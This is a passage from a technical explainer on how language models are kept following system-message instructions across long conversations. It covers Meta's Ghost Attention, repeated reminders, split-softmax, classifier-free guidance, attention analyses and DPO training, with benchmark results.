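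5. Change the instruction halfway through some conversations and cancel it in others. Score whether the model follows the new instruction and whether it has dropped the old one, because a model can start answering in French and still be Napoleon.

6. Check what the training has cost. Li and colleagues put questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, to the model in the middle of a conversation, which shows whether the model can still answer well while holding to its instruction. Run a set of ordinary conversations with no instruction at all, too, to make sure that neither copy has picked up a persona or a love of tennis that nobody asked for.

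## Other methods: reminders, attention changes and newer training data

The closest alternative to GAtt is repeating the instruction while the model is in use, which GAtt imitates. Other methods increase the model's attention to the instruction as it generates text, or train it on more realistic conversations with system messages.

### Reminders

Repetition takes up tokens and is less reliable than one might expect. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) introduced VerIFY, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University with conversations of up to 50 turns. A program can check each of its 28 instructions, such as answering in bullet points or never using the word "green". The tested model writes only the last reply, and ready-made questions and answers fill the earlier turns. The researchers used three versions of those answers: one edited so that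 all of them obeyed the instruction, one edited so that all of them broke it, and one left unedited. Half of the final questions make the instruction harder to follow, for example by asking what colour grass is when the model must not say "green".

The instruction appeared either in the first user message only or in every user message. The table shows how often the last reply followed the instruction, averaged over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

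| Model | Earlier replies disobey, instruction once | Earlier replies disobey, every turn | Earlier replies obey, instruction once | Earlier replies obey, every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 14% | 11% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 48% | 51% | 70% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 34% | 68% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 53% | 81% | 90% |

The earlier replies mattered more than the reminders. For Llama 3 70B, repeating the instruction added 9 to 18 points, while earlier replies that followed it added 36 to 46. The model also copied the style of earlier replies when the conversation contained no instruction. It then met the style requirements about 4% of the time after unedited replies and 51% of the time after replies that met them.

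This may help explain the sharp contrast in Meta's test of GAtt. The transcript of the first few turns influences whether the model stays in character later, so early lapses make further lapses likely. A modest improvement at the start could therefore grow into a large difference by turn 20.

If the earlier replies in GAtt data come from the original dialogue and ignore the instruction, repeating the instruction will not always produce a new reply that follows it. With unedited replies and the instruction in every message, Llama 3 70B complied in 75% of VerIFY's 10-turn cases and 61% of its 50-turn cases. VerIFY's awkward final questions lower these figures, but the sampled replies probably still need filtering.

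Robinette and colleagues also compared six remedies for a lapse. They took conversations in which the replies followed the instruction, inserted one that broke it five turns before the end, and applied a remedy whenever they detected a violation. The simplest remedy repeats the instruction in the next user message, which uses about 30 tokens, and another also explains what was wrong, which uses about 50. The others rewrite the bad reply in the transcript, replace the whole transcript with a summary, combine an explanation with a corrected reply and a reminder, or change the model's attention. The table again gives average compliance.

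| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.4% | 61.7% | 80.0% |
| Reminder | 63.3% | 77.6% | 65.4% | 84.3% |
| Explanation and reminder | 63.1% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 86.3% |
| Rewritten reply | 63.6% | 52.4% | 61.2% | 80.4% |
| Summary | 61.0% | 79.4% | 60.0% | 78.8% |
| Combination | 53.7% | 73.5% | 61.8% | 84.8% |
| Attention change | 41.0% | 83.1% | not reported | not reported |

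The attention change gave the largest gain, from 46.4 to 83.1. This is a relative increase of 79%, the paper's "up to 79%" improvement. The same change made Gemma 7B worse, mostly because the model often avoided answering. A reminder, with or without an explanation, helped all four models and came within about six points of the attention change on Gemma 2 27B, so it is the safer choice.

Sending a reminder only after a lapse saves tokens, but the lapse has to be detected first. A short program can check for bullet points, while checking a persona such as Napoleon requires a second model as judge. Reminders about forbidden words also need care, because the combined remedy made Gemma 7B worse at obeying prohibitions. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure to the forbidden words. VerIFY puts all its instructions in user messages and does not test system messages. The difference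 is small for Llama 2, whose format includes the system message in the first user message.

### Changing attention while the model runs

VerIFY's attention change, Instruction Guided Attention, calculates one set of attention weights for the instruction and another for the rest of the conversation. It then mixes the two results, with 60% from the instruction and 40% from everything else, so the instruction keeps its 60% share however long the conversation becomes. When the instruction's share was 80%, Gemma 7B wrote mostly gibberish.

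Li and colleagues had earlier proposed a gentler method, split-softmax, after measuring attention in LLaMA2-7B. For one attention head, they added up the weight on all the system message's tokens during 12 generated conversations. The total stayed almost level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had been spreading its weight evenly over a growing number of tokens, the total would also have declined steadily within replies. They explain the pattern using a simplified mathematical model, in which the language model's own words stay close to the text already in the conversation, while the other speaker's messages add something new.

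Split-softmax restores some of the lost weight. Let $\alpha_i$ be the weight a head gives to token $i$, and let $\pi$ be the total for the system message. The method raises that total from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and scales the other weights down to make room:

$$\alpha'_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system message} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

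If the system message gets 4% of a head's attention and $k$ is 0.5, its share rises to $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 20%, so each of its tokens gets five times its former weight. Every other token keeps about 83% of its weight, so the total is still one. A share of 25% would only double, to 50%. The boost is strongest where the system message has lost the most attention. Setting $k$ to 1 leaves the model unchanged.

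Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. One was repetition, which inserted the system message before each user message with a chosen probability. The other was classifier-free guidance, which calculates the next-token probabilities twice, with and without the system message, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \hat{p} = \log p_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

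Here a $\gamma$ of 1 gives ordinary prompting, and larger values strengthen the effect of the system message.

All three methods improved adherence but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For a given loss of accuracy, split-softmax matched or beat the other two on adherence, averaged over eight rounds of conversation, but the comparison used only five system messages. Split-softmax did best in the early rounds and repetition in the later ones, while guidance worked very well in the first round and then became less effective. Repetition may therefore still be the better choice when an instruction has to last and the context window has room for it.

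Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, later tried classifier-free guidance and split-softmax on newer models, in tests where users contradict or distract from the system message. Split-softmax helped little in any configuration, even when they applied it only to some of the middle layers. Classifier-free guidance, with an added filter against implausible words, raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the distraction test from 61.9% to 78.8%. These results suggest that split-softmax is not a general remedy, but they do not refute the earlier result, because the tests measure something different from gradual drift.

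Neither split-softmax nor guidance needs training. Split-softmax also adds no text to the conversation, but guidance has to run the model twice. Both require control over the software that runs the model, so customers who can use a model only through a company's standard interface are usually limited to reminders.

### Does attention explain GAtt's effect?

Touvron and colleagues compare two attention maps, with and without GAtt, for a single dialogue in which the model has to act as Oscar Wilde. With GAtt, attention to the system message stays high for a larger part of the dialogue. The maps show the maximum attention across the network, with neighbouring tokens grouped together. Even the smallest Llama 2 has 1,024 attention heads, so a high value could come from one head while the rest gave the system message almost no weight.

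Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B-chat gives more attention to system messages than LLaMA2-7B, the pretrained model behind it, and they attribute the difference to RLHF. The chat model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and probably GAtt, so the comparison can't show which step caused the difference.

Across a wider range of models, *SysBench* reports a positive correlation between the attention that system messages receive and how well models follow them. This correlation is consistent with attention improving adherence, but it would also appear if better training improved both separately.

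Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gives a reason to distrust attention weights as evidence. Xiang put two different prompts before the same text and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained as the text went on. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the gap shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7. At 0.65, the gap shrinks to about 22% of its size when the text becomes ten times as long. In a fully trained model, the attention weights on the prompt did not predict this rate. Much of the weight went to "attention sinks", such as the first token, which attract attention but carry no information specific to the prompt. Meta's maps could include such sinks, since the system message comes at the start, but sinks alone would not explain a difference between the two maps.

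However, when Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores in Pythia-160m, a small pretrained model, the exponent in the last layer fell from 0.65 to 0.48. An equally strong boost to a stretch of the text after the prompt lowered it only to 0.63. Boosting the prompt made the model 2.6% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and then held eight-turn conversations with it in English. The model stayed in French throughout 78% of the conversations without a boost, and 84% or 91% with boosts of two different strengths. With 32 conversations per setting, these are trends and not statistically significant. In a separate test with a single long reply of fixed length, the boost raised the share of outputs that talked about the instruction in their second half from 19% to between 56% and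 69%, though much of this was filler after the story had ended. In the eight-turn conversations, the model's extra mentions of the instruction came mostly in the first reply.

Attention must play some part in GAtt, because a transformer has no other way to move information between token positions. If the earlier replies in the training data don't follow the instruction, the model can get the instruction to act as Napoleon only from the first message. But GAtt could work without increasing the attention weight on that message. Later tokens can pick up information from the instruction and pass it on, and training can change what a head extracts from a token without changing the token's weight.

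During a conversation, the model's own earlier replies can also help it keep following an instruction. Xiang found that a classifier could often identify the language of a prompt from the generated text alone after 512 tokens, but not the prompt's details, phrasing or genre. A model told to speak French may continue in French largely because its previous replies are in French.

GAtt may work partly by making the model pay more attention to the system message, but Meta's single dialogue does not establish this. A better test would compare attention over many dialogues, then reduce the GAtt model's attention to the system message to the level of the model without GAtt. If the GAtt model then followed its instructions no better than the other model, attention would explain most of the effect.

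### Training on realistic system messages

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected data for Llama 3 by having annotators write system messages, talk to the model, and judge how consistently it followed the messages as the conversation went on. These messages covered the length, format and tone of replies as well as personas, a wider range than the hobbies, languages and public figures in GAtt's training data.

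Meta used these preferences in reward modelling, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains directly on pairs of replies to the same prompt, without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

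where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before DPO, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy did. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to that copy. GAtt only shows the model a good reply, whereas DPO also shows it a bad one to avoid.

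Meta's description of this training does not mention GAtt or report how much the new data improved adherence. Mu and colleagues note that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 reports give little analysis of how the models behave with system messages. Their own study is more informative because they published their data and tested each training step.

The researchers collected 1,850 system messages from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where users share customised assistants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the system message, and GPT-4o wrote the replies. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers combined these 18,497 examples with seven other datasets, for a total of about 151,000 examples. For DPO, they used about 30,000 pairs. Roughly a third of these paired a preferred reply from GPT-4o with a rejected one from Mistral 7B,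 a weaker model that violated the system message more often.

The table shows how this training affected Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The first column of scores covers handwritten requests to realistic assistants, and some of these requests conflict with the system message. The distraction test fills the conversation with 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation.

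| Training | Realistic requests | Distractions | Rule conflicts | Checkable constraints | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 47.3% | 61.9% | 54.9% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.6% | 29.2% | 78.7% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| DPO | 72.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% | 77.0% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 66.9% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 83.8% | 66.0% |

Fine-tuning alone helped with rule conflicts but more than halved the score on distractions. Seven of the eight datasets contained only single-turn conversations, so the model may have lost some of its ability to handle longer ones. Adding DPO raised the distraction score above its original level, even though the new pairs from realistic assistants were also single-turn. GAtt is also a form of supervised fine-tuning, so the drop is a reason to test GAtt for side effects, although its examples contain several turns.

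GPT-4o wrote many of the preferred replies and also judged the first two tests, which could favour a model trained to imitate it. The gain on checkable constraints is harder to explain this way, because programs score that test. None of the tests tracks one instruction turn by turn, so they don't measure how much the training reduces drift. Earlier turns did affect the model with both kinds of training. More examples of the unrelated task made the test harder for it when they were spread over several turns, but not when they were all in one message. This agrees with VerIFY's finding that models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies.

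GAtt could produce preference pairs for DPO without human annotators or a stronger model. The model would write the preferred reply with the instruction in every user message, and the rejected reply with the instruction only in the first. A filter would have to remove pairs in which both replies followed the instruction or the preferred one didn't. Training on these pairs would target the difference that a reminder makes, but its benefit over ordinary GAtt is untested.

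### Has GAtt had successors?

No published training recipe since Llama 2 appears to both use GAtt's sampling and training steps and cite it as the source. Llama 3's conversation-level preferences and the Berkeley data have the same aim as GAtt but use different training examples. Split-softmax also has this aim, but it changes the model's calculations instead of its training. Recent work on context distillation is closer to GAtt in method but cites Askell and colleagues as its source.

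GAtt was most likely to reappear in Llama 3, since Meta had developed the method and was still working on the same problem. Meta may have found that preferences over whole conversations made GAtt unnecessary, or it may have kept some version of it without saying so.
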